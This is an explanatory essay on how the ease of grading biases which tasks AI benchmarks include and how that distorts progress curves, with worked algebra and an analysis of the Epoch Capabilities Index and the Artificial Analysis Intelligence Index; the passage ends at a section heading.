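# How the ease of grading decides which benchmarks measure AI progress

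## How benchmark scores become a progress curve, and when selection biases it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring an AI system's answers. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a research community adopts the tasks and scoring rule as a common way to compare models. Because the tasks do not change, models from different years can take the same test. A progress curve is a line through the best score at each date.

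MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, shows how a benchmark's progress curve rises and then flattens. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Scores then levelled off. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Researchers then built a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best model at launch scored 13.4%. The lower score reflects the harder test rather than a decline in AI. To draw one line through both tests, analysts use models that took several benchmarks to put the scores on a common scale, a step called stitching. This produces a composite index, which gives each model a single number. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a leading example.

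People use these curves to judge something wider than the tests, such as how fast AI is getting better at paid work. The full set of tasks that a curve is meant to describe is its target population, and the benchmark tasks are a sample from it, though rarely a random one. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from the main research conferences. Only 17.1% used random sampling for even part of their tasks, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that happened to be at hand. People chose the rest of the tasks, and ease of grading had a lot to do with which ones they chose.

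### What grading costs

The cheapest grading method is answer matching, in which a program compares the model's final answer with a stored one. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching and 40.7% used no other method. But the stored answers can be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that, of 99 physics questions examined closely from Humanity's Last Exam, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, on metal fatigue, depends on a maximum number of load cycles. The key assumes ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that picks it gets no credit. Mathematics benchmarks have similar problems. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) recount that Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds benchmarks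 and tracks AI progress, revised 135 of the 350 problems in its FrontierMath set and removed 12 more, which puts the error rate at 42%.

Benchmarks usually grade code with software tests. SWE-bench, the best-known example, uses real bug reports from open-source projects. The model sees the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and writes a change. Hidden tests then check that the change fixes the bug and breaks nothing else. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from the 500-problem Verified edition. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In one case, the tests import a function by a name that the bug report never mentions, so a correct repair fails unless the model happens to choose the same name. The auditors picked problems that a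 strong model had often failed, so the rate for all 500 must be lower. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the successor benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Tests can also be too lax. For 9.4% of that benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass.

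Running an AI agent through such tasks is expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median at $163 for one pass over SWE-bench Verified and roughly $800 for one agent on eight benchmarks, and *EarlyEval* (2026) cites a single pass over a benchmark with images that cost more than $2,200. But most of this money goes to running the model, and would be spent even if humans did the grading. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 21,730 agent runs for about $40,000, which is less than two dollars a run, including scoring.

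Where no program can check the output, a language model can grade it against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *PaperBench* (2025) asks agents to reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch. Experts took tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand. A model grader did it for about $66 and scored 0.83 against human verdicts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0.5. Each rubric, however, took several weeks to write, with help from one of the original paper's authors. For short texts, grading with a model is almost free. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports prices from $0.37 to $4.11 per thousand checks of one answer against one criterion, depending on the language model.

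How far to trust a model grader depends on the rubric's criteria. In *MKA* (2026), where the criteria are objective checks such as computed values and required fields, the grader agreed with experts at a kappa of 0.911. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is complete agreement.) On the professional reasoning tasks of *PRBench* (2025), the better model graders reached about 0.60, close to the 0.589 agreement between two experts. Rubric scores can also fail to capture quality. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), GPT-5.4's rankings from rubric scores correlated with the human rankings at only 0.200, versus 0.375 when graders compared pieces of work directly.

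Human review, in which a person judges whether the whole piece of work is good enough to use, is the expensive grading method. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare AI output with human work on 220 office tasks. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the design called for nine per task for each model. Testing one model would therefore take 1,980 comparisons, or roughly a working year of expert time. This would cost about $100,000 at $50 an hour, which Lee says is the minimum that the evaluation group METR pays programmers. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

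So human review is not much more consistent than the other methods. It can grade work that they can't, but people have to repeat the review for each new model. Automatic scoring takes work mainly at the start. Bercovich (2026) says in *Good Benchmarks* that contributors to Terminal-Bench, a test of agents at the command line, spent thousands of hours writing and reviewing tasks. After that, anyone can score another model for the cost of running it. Because a progress curve needs scores for dozens of models over several years, the cost of scoring each model matters more than the cost of building the benchmark.

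### The standard recipe

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) describes the usual reasoning benchmark as a set of tasks that are text only, short, easy to grade, and doable by expert humans, within several hours, better than by AI. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fit this description and lasted about two years before models saturated it, meaning that their scores bunched near the top. The newsletter recommends giving up at least one of the four features, but warns that benchmarks that do so take more time and money.

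The extra time and money needed vary a good deal. Benchmarks that don't rely on text can be quick to make. Epoch's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of flat-pack furniture, then asked models which step of the manual first uses each part. Top models scored around 40%. One person could make a benchmark like that in a week. Long tasks are more expensive, partly because someone has to measure how long they take people. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, if it could find a programmer free to do it. Benchmarks can also include tasks beyond human ability. Epoch, for example, collects unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check.

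All three of these departures keep easy grading, so a builder can follow most of Epoch's advice without ever testing work that is hard to score. For that work, the newsletter suggests using existing judges. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the official graders marked AI proofs by the same criteria as the students' proofs. Law reviews and short-story contests could also provide judges. But human grading is slow. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast with two of its benchmark builders, Tom Adamczewski says that human grading would once have been "ludicrous" for benchmarks of a thousand samples, and Greg Burnham concedes that with human judges, builders can no longer get a new model's score as soon as it is released.

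Benchmark builders' instructions favor questions whose answers can be checked. The mathematicians in Leipzig asked contributors for questions with a unique, unguessable answer, such as a number or a polynomial, and ruled out proofs, though proofs are most of what research mathematicians produce. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, sought simple tasks that models get wrong, but left out image generation so that they could grade outputs objectively. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, say that designers typically pick items that are clearly answerable and have a verifiable truth, which they describe as purposive sampling. shash42, a blogger on AI research, calls this a practical compromise in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, but adds that tasks that are easy to collect and quick to verify often cover only a narrow part of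 the ability the benchmark is named after.

Selection happens a second time when researchers decide which benchmarks to analyse. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies saturation in a set of benchmarks meant to be representative, but its selection rules excluded benchmarks with ambiguous scoring and all non-text benchmarks.

### Level bias and slope bias

A lopsided sample can mislead in two ways. Level bias makes the measured score too high or too low at a given date, while slope bias makes the measured rate of improvement too fast or too slow. A curve can have a large level bias and no slope bias, and only slope bias distorts an estimate of how fast AI is progressing.

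The size of the slope bias follows from a little algebra. For each task in the target population, let r be its rate of improvement, in percentage points of success per year, and let p be its chance of entering the dataset. Write E for an average over the whole population. The true rate of progress is then E(r). The dataset counts each task in proportion to p, so if it is reasonably large it will show a rate of about E(pr) / E(p). The bias is the difference:

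E(pr) / E(p) − E(r) = [E(pr) − E(p)E(r)] / E(p) = Cov(p, r) / E(p)

The last step is the definition of covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Survey statisticians use the same expression for the bias that arises when some people are more likely than others to answer a questionnaire. The number of tasks does not appear in the expression. If builders double every p, the top and bottom of the fraction both double, so the bias doesn't change. A bigger dataset assembled in the same way therefore has the same bias, with narrower error bars.

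Suppose, for example, that programs can check 30% of the target work, and that models improve by 20 points a year on that work and by 10 on the other 70%. The true average is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13 points a year. If 90% of the dataset is checkable, it will show 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 19 points a year, almost 50% more than the true average. The formula gives the same gap. A dataset would have this mix if, say, each checkable task had a 21% chance of being included and every other task had a 1% chance. Then E(p) is 0.07, the covariance is 0.42, and the bias is 0.42 / 0.07 = 6 points a year.

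Keep that dataset and change only the speeds:

| Yearly gain, checkable work | Yearly gain, other work | True average | Dataset shows | Slope bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 13 | 19 | +6 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 17 | 11 | −6 |

The selection is equally severe in every row, but it distorts the slope only where gradability and speed of improvement are correlated. If AI improved faster at hard-to-grade work, the benchmarks would understate progress. Showing that benchmarks overrepresent checkable tasks is easy, but it doesn't establish whether the slope is biased. Establishing that requires measuring how fast AI improves at the other tasks, which are hard to grade.

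The same formula gives the bias in level, with the score in place of r. In the middle row, if models start at 60% on checkable work and 30% on the rest, the true level is 39% but the dataset shows 57%. A year later the figures are 54% and 72%, so the curve is 18 points too high throughout but has the correct slope. In the top row, the error grows by 6 points every year.

Grader errors also affect a curve's level and slope differently. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), models marked real student projects out of 100. Every model was harsher than the teaching assistants, by 6.3 points on average for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 48.1 for GPT-6 Sol. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), all the models that graded research plans were too lenient. Either error makes the level wrong, but the slope would still be right if the error stayed the same size as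 the work improved and builders kept the same grader from year to year. Switching from Haiku to Sol midway would lower scores by about 40 points with no change in the work.

The algebra assumes that p stays fixed and that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. In real datasets, p changes as builders retire old benchmarks and add new ones. If models score 60% on checkable tasks and 30% on the rest, reducing the checkable share from 90% to 50% lowers the average from 57% to 45%, even though the models haven't changed. Stitching is meant to correct for this. The second assumption may also be wrong. The essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* explains that including many tasks of similar difficulty in a test stretches that region of the scale, so ten points early and ten points late can represent quite different amounts of progress.

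### Tasks that models fail

Ease of grading is one of several filters. Another, nearly as common, is a preference for tasks that current models get wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) accepted an exact-match question only if every model tested got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. In Leipzig, a question was eligible only if no more than three of five models solved it. Kelly and colleagues required only that at least one of five models make an error in four attempts.

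This filter lowers scores when the benchmark opens, and it can also make later progress look faster than it is. Suppose models have already mastered half of the target work, and score zero on the other half but gain 20 points a year on it. Their true score across all the work starts at 50% and rises 10 points a year. On a benchmark made only of the work they fail, their score starts at zero and rises 20 points a year, twice the true rate. Part of the early rise may also be chance, because models answer somewhat at random and may get a question right on the next try after failing it once.

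Scores on the Leipzig questions did rise quickly, with the best model solving 44 of the 100 in May 2026 and 91 in late September. The two results are not directly comparable, because the September models had web search and could execute code. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 90 questions with a code interpreter and only 68 without. Still, benchmark builders have reason to choose questions that models are close to solving. In the model that Esposito and Zhang set out, an item best distinguishes good systems from one another when its difficulty matches what the leading systems can just about do, and scores on such an item are also likely to change soon.

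Selecting tasks that models fail can also pick out tasks on which they improve slowly. Suppose models score 50% on half of the target tasks and gain 20 points a year there, but gain only 2 points a year on the half they fail. Their average gain across all the tasks is 11 points a year, but a benchmark made only of the failed half shows 2. Visual perception may be one of these slow areas. It accounts for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text. These results come from a single date, though, so they don't yet show how fast models are improving. The best five models already answer 96% to 98% of that benchmark correctly on one try. A question could be included because the weakest of the five screening models made a mistake on it, and the builders then kept only families of questions whose original version at least three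 of four people had solved.

More filters act later in a benchmark's life. Akhtar and colleagues rated 29 of their 60 benchmarks as highly saturated. When builders retire such benchmarks, they remove tasks with no room to improve, which makes the average of the rest rise faster. Leaked answers also steepen the curve. OpenAI found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce the original repair, or specific details of the problem text, for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Broken tasks flatten the curve because they limit how high good models can score. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports an automated audit of 168 benchmarks that flagged critical issues in more than a quarter of the tasks. Removing flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.

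A task's p combines the effects of all these filters, and the formula uses only that final p. A positive covariance from one filter can cancel or outweigh a negative one from another, so a list of the filters isn't enough to determine the sign of the total covariance.

There are arguments both for and against the idea that easily graded tasks improve faster than others. Developers can train models directly on tasks with checkable rewards, which should speed up progress on those tasks. But Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that scores are highly correlated across nominally different domains, and says models may now be "getting better at everything all at once", though it leaves open whether this includes harder-to-verify tasks. The correlation is weaker evidence of equal speed than it looks, because scores that rise at different rates can still be perfectly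 correlated, as in the example above, where checkable work gains 20 points a year and the rest gains 10.

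## What two composite indices admit: Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis

The people who run a composite index set its admission rules, which determine which benchmarks enter it, and decide how much each benchmark counts. Together, these choices set p for every task. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores that Epoch and other groups have measured over several years, and uses a statistical fit to determine how much each benchmark counts. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, produces its Intelligence Index by running every model through the same nine evaluations and averaging the results with fixed weights.

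ECI scores have no natural unit. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. It is 24 points above GPT-5, a larger gap than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Epoch's admission rules

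Epoch AI aims for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. None of these aims is about grading, but the admission rules favor benchmarks that are easy to grade.

One of Epoch's rules is that scores must lie between 0 and 1, because the ECI's equation predicts a score between 0% and 100%. This rule excludes benchmarks such as WebDev Arena, where people see websites built by two models and vote for the better one. The votes produce Elo ratings, which rank models by their wins and losses against each other and have no maximum.

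The rule doesn't exclude human judgment as such. A benchmark in which experts passed or failed each piece of work would qualify. But pairwise comparison is a common way to grade work that has no single correct answer, so the rule removes more of that work than of anything else. It also isn't mathematically necessary. In the standard Elo formula, a model rated R beats an opponent rated R₀ with probability

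1 / (1 + 10^((R₀ − R)/400)).

If Epoch chose one fixed opponent, every rating would become a number between 0 and 1. A model rated 200 points above the opponent would score 0.76.

Epoch also requires the benchmarks it runs itself to be easy to run, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method behind the ECI. It started with GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, partly because they were "convenient to run". For results from outside leaderboards, it favors benchmarks that reflect valuable real-world tasks and would cost too much to run in-house. The index can therefore include a benchmark that is expensive to grade if someone else pays for the grading and keeps testing new models.

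Epoch has since become more willing to pay for long runs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch built with METR. A model rebuilds existing programs from scratch, sometimes working for weeks, and some of the programs are tens of thousands of lines long. Running the benchmark is expensive, but grading it doesn't have to be, because a grader can compare the copy's behavior with the original program's.

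The remaining rule concerns models, which in 2025 needed scores on at least four benchmarks. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced the current method to give better-justified uncertainty estimates. Under this method, Epoch AI's *Methodology* now requires at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after normalisation, because scores near the top or bottom of a benchmark are weak evidence of which model is better. A model with 95% on ten old benchmarks and 3% on five new ones would not qualify, despite having 15 scores.

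This rule also makes automatically scored benchmarks more useful, because Epoch can place a new frontier model only if somebody has already run it on several benchmarks of about the right difficulty. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so the average benchmark had scores for about 35 models. Grading GDPval with human experts costs roughly $100,000 a model, by the estimate given earlier. At that rate, grading 35 models on one benchmark would cost $3.5 million. Even with mostly cheap benchmarks, Epoch had only about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. Ho and colleagues call the need for enough data the main practical constraint on their method.

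Some of the stated aims also favor benchmarks that are easy to grade, because a benchmark is more likely to become widely used if any laboratory can score it with a script. Other aims conflict with the need for a long history. HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, which are multiple-choice tests of common sense from 2019, are saturated and not close to paid work, but Epoch includes older tests so that the scale can measure weaker models.

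### What grades the benchmarks

Ho and colleagues report 38 benchmarks, but their tables have 39 rows, five for benchmarks that Epoch runs and 34 for external ones. A separate list in the paper adds BoolQ and MCBench, for a total of 41 names. The tables list each benchmark's metric but not its grader, so the breakdown below sorts the 39 rows by how each benchmark is usually scored.

| Usual grading method | Number | Benchmarks |
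|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a stored answer | 25 | Adversarial NLI, ARC-AGI, ARC Challenge, BIG-Bench Hard, CommonSenseQA 2, Fiction.LiveBench, FrontierMath, GeoBench, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, HellaSwag, LAMBADA, LiveBench, MATH Level 5, MMLU, OpenBookQA, OTIS Mock AIME, PIQA, ScienceQA, SimpleBench, SuperGLUE, TriviaQA, VideoMME, Visual Physics Comprehension Test, WinoGrande |
| A program checks what the model built or did | 10 | Aider polyglot, Balrog, CadEval, Cybench, Factorio Learning Environment, GSO-Bench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, WeirdML |
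| A model grader probably does at least part of the scoring | 4 | DeepResearch Bench, Lech Mazur Writing, OSUniverse, The Agent Company |
| Human review | 0 | None |

By this count, about 90% of the benchmarks have an answer or outcome that a program can check. These include more than simple quizzes. Cybench tests whether models can break into systems, GSO-Bench whether they can make software run faster, and CadEval whether they can design three-dimensional objects.

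Lech Mazur Writing is the clearest exception. Models write short stories, and the benchmark reports a mean rubric score. It is the only one of the 39 benchmarks that mainly measures how well a model writes.

The task in DeepResearch Bench is to write research reports, which are hard to grade, but the index uses the benchmark's score for overall citation accuracy, one of the easier features to check. A report can cite its sources accurately and still be shallow or fail to answer the question. OSUniverse and The Agent Company, which test computer use and office work, are harder to classify because a program can verify some results, such as a changed setting, more easily than others. Depending on how one classifies these borderline cases, hard-to-grade work makes up one to four of the 39 benchmarks, or 3% to 10%.

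Ho and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They say that existing benchmarks are far from covering all economically useful tasks, and that their own set, though diverse, is probably biased toward areas such as mathematics and reasoning. They suggest that users could choose different benchmarks or give more weight to the ones they trust, but that works only if the relevant benchmarks are already in the data. Someone who wanted creative writing to make up 20% of this index would have to base the entire 20% on one rubric.

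They also tested how much the choice of benchmarks matters by removing a random fraction of them, refitting the index, and repeating this 100 times. The median rate of progress was 0.54 capability units a year (in the paper's own units, before the rescaling to 130 and 150), almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. So the rate doesn't depend on a handful of benchmarks. But a random subset of a collection that is 90% checkable will also be about 90% checkable. In the bias formula, random removal reduces every p by the same proportion on average, so it leaves the bias unchanged.

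In a test closer to the question, they sorted the benchmarks by whether any of eight large AI developers had ever publicly reported a score on them. Fifteen of the 41 had no reported score, including all four in the table's model-grader row. Using only benchmarks from 2024 or later, Ho and colleagues then compared nine reported benchmarks with ten unreported ones. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported set, or about a fifth of a year of progress at the average rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size, so the difference could be due to chance. In any case, most of the unreported benchmarks also have automatic scoring, and the test compares levels of capability rather than rates of improvement.

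Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. This is good evidence that the ECI ranks models sensibly on the kinds of work it includes, but it doesn't show that the mix of benchmarks hardly matters. The comparison could only include benchmarks with results for enough of the same models, which favors those that are cheap to run. And as the earlier example showed, scores on two benchmarks can be highly correlated even if they improve at different speeds.

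### When one benchmark counts twice

The ECI uses a model's average score on each benchmark rather than its results on individual questions, because question-level results are often unavailable. MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions therefore produce one number per model. Ho and colleagues point out that if someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the fit would treat them as two benchmarks and give the same questions double the weight.

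Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, because the 2025 method minimises the sum of squared errors, with one error for each score. If the index predicts a model's score on the whole benchmark with an error of e, that benchmark adds e² to the sum. Each half would also have an error of about e, so together they would add about 2e². Combining benchmarks reduces their weight. LiveBench, for example, covers several subjects but counts only once because it enters as one global average.

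FrontierMath shows how this can happen. It had one row in the 2025 tables. Epoch AI's current list, *Included benchmarks*, has four entries for it: old and new versions of Tiers 1–3, and old and new versions of Tier 4. Tier 4 is harder, so this is only partly a case of splitting. But the old and new versions probably overlap heavily, because the revision mentioned earlier left 203 of the 350 problems unchanged. If a model has scores on both versions, those problems count twice.

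Splitting benchmarks has little effect on the balance between easy and hard grading, because checkable work already dominates. Suppose an index has nine checkable benchmarks and one that needs judgment, all weighted equally. If three of the checkable benchmarks are split in two, with each half counting as a full benchmark, the share of judged work falls from 10% to 7.7%. At the speeds used earlier, 20 points a year for checkable work and 10 for judged work, the measured rate rises from 19 to 19.2. Splitting can change the mix of subjects more. If the three split benchmarks were the only ones about mathematics, the share of mathematics would rise from 30% to 46%.

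Ho and colleagues suggest fitting the index to individual questions once enough data is available. Splitting a benchmark would then not affect the index. But unless Epoch adjusted the weights, each benchmark would count in proportion to its number of questions, and the benchmarks that are easiest to grade have the most questions. MMLU would count about 73 times as much as GDPval's 220 expert-judged tasks.

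### The benchmarks Epoch added in 2026

Epoch AI's *Overview* reported that the ECI used 41 benchmarks in June 2026. That month, Epoch added nine benchmarks to its online collection, covering agentic work, cybersecurity, algorithm engineering, forecasting and research-level physics. By July 8 it had added another 13, and Epoch said seven of the latest additions also fed into the index. The current fit uses 59 benchmarks to score 264 models.

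It is less clear whether the share of hard-to-grade work has risen. Epoch now runs 13 of the 59 entries itself. The new ones include chess puzzles, short factual questions, MirrorCode, and EBR-bench, which tests whether models learn from experience by having them play a complex board game repeatedly. These broaden the skills the ECI covers, but they still have a correct answer or a measurable outcome. Any increase in hard-to-grade work would have to come mainly from the 46 external entries.

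At least one external addition, APEX-Agents, counts as hard to grade. It tests models on professional-service work, and Artificial Analysis grades its own version with a rubric. If the four borderline benchmarks from 2025 are all still in the index, APEX-Agents brings the total to five out of 59, or 8%, compared with 10% in 2025. Two more would be enough to raise the share above its old level, but it may have stayed flat or even fallen as the pool grew. Epoch is trying to test more of this work, and in July it advertised for a researcher to evaluate frontier models on "hard-to-grade tasks".

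Easy grading doesn't guarantee a benchmark a place in an index. Many cybersecurity tasks have a clear test of success, such as whether the model retrieved a hidden piece of text. Yet Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* notes that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch used 34 additional cybersecurity benchmarks to build a separate cyber index. If it had added them all to the general index, they would make up 37% of its 93 entries. Epoch's choices about subject matter can therefore change the mix of benchmarks as much as its rules on scoring.

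### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis avoids stitching by running all the evaluations itself. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0, released in October 2026, and a November update that kept the same weights. Knowledge work, coding, science and a general category each count for 25%.

| Evaluation | Weight | What models do | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Produce files for long business projects | Models apply rubrics and compare pairs of submissions |
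| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Change open-source software | Software tests, plus a model with a rubric |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer questions about long professional documents | A model with a rubric |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Answer factual questions | A model compares the response with a stored answer |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer expert-level questions | A model compares the response with a stored answer |
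| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Carry out scientific work at the command line | Tests |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Do software and systems work at the command line | Tests |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Solve research problems in physics | A program on a grading server |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Complete office workflows in simulated apps | A program checks the final state of the apps |

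Model graders help score 60% of the index by weight, but a smaller share tests hard-to-grade work. For 25% of the weight, the model only decides whether a response matches a stored answer, which allows for different wording but still relies on questions with known answers. For the other 35%, a model applies a rubric or judges quality. That 35% is an upper limit, because FrontierCode combines such judgments with tests and gives a zero to any attempt that fails a blocking check. It is still well above the comparable share of benchmarks in the 2025 ECI dataset, which is 3% to 10%.

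The AutomationBench tasks show that some of the ordinary work in many office jobs can be scored automatically too. Models work in simulated versions of Gmail, Salesforce, Slack and other products, and a program then checks whether they made the required changes. They get no credit for a task if they break something they should have left alone. This method works best for tasks that end in a change to a database, and less well for persuading a client or writing a strategy.

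For work without such a clear outcome, the model graders often receive less information than a human reviewer would. AA-Briefcase gives models projects with thousands of source files. The grader that checks a submission against the rubric receives the submission but not the sources it cites, and is instructed to judge whether citations are present, specific and well formed, rather than whether they are true. Other graders compare pairs of submissions for their analysis and presentation. In GDP.pdf, the grader receives the task, the answer and one criterion, but not the original document. A false statement can therefore pass unless the rubric covers it. Dividing the review into small checks makes it affordable for a program that tests many models, but the result measures how well the work meets the rubric, which may differ from whether a client could use it.

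Artificial Analysis also accepts the pairwise ratings that Epoch excludes. It converts a model's Elo rating on AA-Briefcase to a score with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000, limited to between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 at its medium setting, which anchors the scale at 1000, gets 0.25. A gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.05 to the score. Because AA-Briefcase has a 15% weight, that gain adds 0.75 points to an index out of 100.

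The 2000 in this formula acts as a second weight. If Artificial Analysis had divided by 1000 instead, the same improvement would add 1.5 points until a model reached the upper limit. AA-Briefcase would still have an official weight of 15%, but twice as much influence on the slope of the index.

The scoring rule for GDP.pdf has a similar effect. Its 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria, almost 13 per task, and an attempt earns credit only if it meets every one. If a model met each criterion 90% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would pass a typical task about 26% of the time. At 95% it would pass about 52% of the time, so a five-point improvement on the criteria would look like a 26-point improvement on the benchmark. Real failures probably cluster in difficult tasks, which would make the effect smaller.

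Quality judgments are a recent and growing part of the index. GDPval-AA, which uses models instead of experts to compare attempts at GDPval's office tasks, was added in January 2026. By June it had the largest weight, at 20%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The shares below are calculated from the published weights and assume that a program checks the banking test in the June version, as one did for that test's predecessor.

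| Version | Model applies a rubric or judges quality | Model matches stored answers | Program checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1, June 2026 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 4.3, September 2026 | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| 5.0, October 2026 | 35% | 25% | 40% |

The October version kept the share of judged work at 35% but changed its content. Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA, halved the weight of GDP.pdf and added FrontierCode. Judged work on business and professional documents fell from 35% to 20% of the index, and judged coding work made up the other 15%. The firm also chose to weight the four categories equally, without basing the weights on data about how people spend their working time.

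These revisions make it hard to draw a long progress curve from the published scores. Between June and October, Artificial Analysis removed every component of the June index or replaced it with a new version. Some replacements were deliberately harder. The hard subset of CritPt, for example, leaves out the 30 problems that seven frontier models solved in all five attempts. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) also switched to newer grader models and reported a slight increase in scores. Claude Opus 5 then led with 63, compared with 60 for the leading model in June, but part of that difference may come from the new graders. To measure progress across these versions, Artificial Analysis would have to rerun the older models on the current tasks with the current graders.

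## How a common scale treats skills that improve at different speeds

Epoch doesn't need to rerun old models on new tests, because the ECI estimates capability and difficulty together from whatever scores exist. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The logistic function, σ, turns the result into a score between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, and a model scores 50% when C equals D. The slope, α, determines how fast scores rise as models get more capable. The equation comes from item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who took different exams. Epoch's software searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores at once, without using release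 dates.

Slopes vary a lot between benchmarks. WeirdML, which tests whether models can write machine-learning code for unusual data, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. When capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

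Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as a sign of how much a benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a model that can do one can soon do the rest, so the curve is steep. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a shallow curve. But a curve can also be shallow because models are improving slowly at the skill the benchmark tests.

### Slow progress appears as a shallow slope

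Suppose that ability at hard-to-grade work grows k times as fast as C, so that it equals kC. The score on a benchmark of that work is then σ(α(kC − D)). Taking k outside the inner bracket gives

σ(α(kC − D)) = σ(αk(C − D/k)).

The right-hand side is the ECI equation with slope αk and difficulty D/k. The fit can therefore match these scores perfectly without changing any model's C, because the benchmark's slope accounts for the slower growth.

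The distance from a 20% to an 80% score is 2 ln 4 / α, or about 2.77 / α. With α = 0.2, that is 14 index points. If k = 0.5, the fitted slope is 0.1 and the distance doubles to 28 points. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so the climb would take two years instead of one:

| Speed relative to C (k) | Fitted slope | Index points from 20% to 80% | Years from 20% to 80% | Index gain per year |
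|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 7 | 0.5 | 14 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 28 | 2 | 14 |

Anyone who plots the benchmark's own scores can see the slow progress, but it doesn't lower the index. A shallow slope doesn't prove that a skill is improving slowly, because a wide range of task difficulty would produce the same slope. To tell which is the cause, researchers need information from outside the scores, such as how long each task takes a person.

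Epoch's choice of units has a similar effect, because it fixes the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 20 points, whatever benchmarks the index contains. If Epoch replaced every benchmark with work graded by judges, and models improved half as fast on that work, the new index would still gain 20 points between June 2024 and August 2025. Epoch therefore says that the absolute slope of the trend is meaningless, but that changes in the slope show progress speeding up or slowing down.

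### Did everything accelerate?

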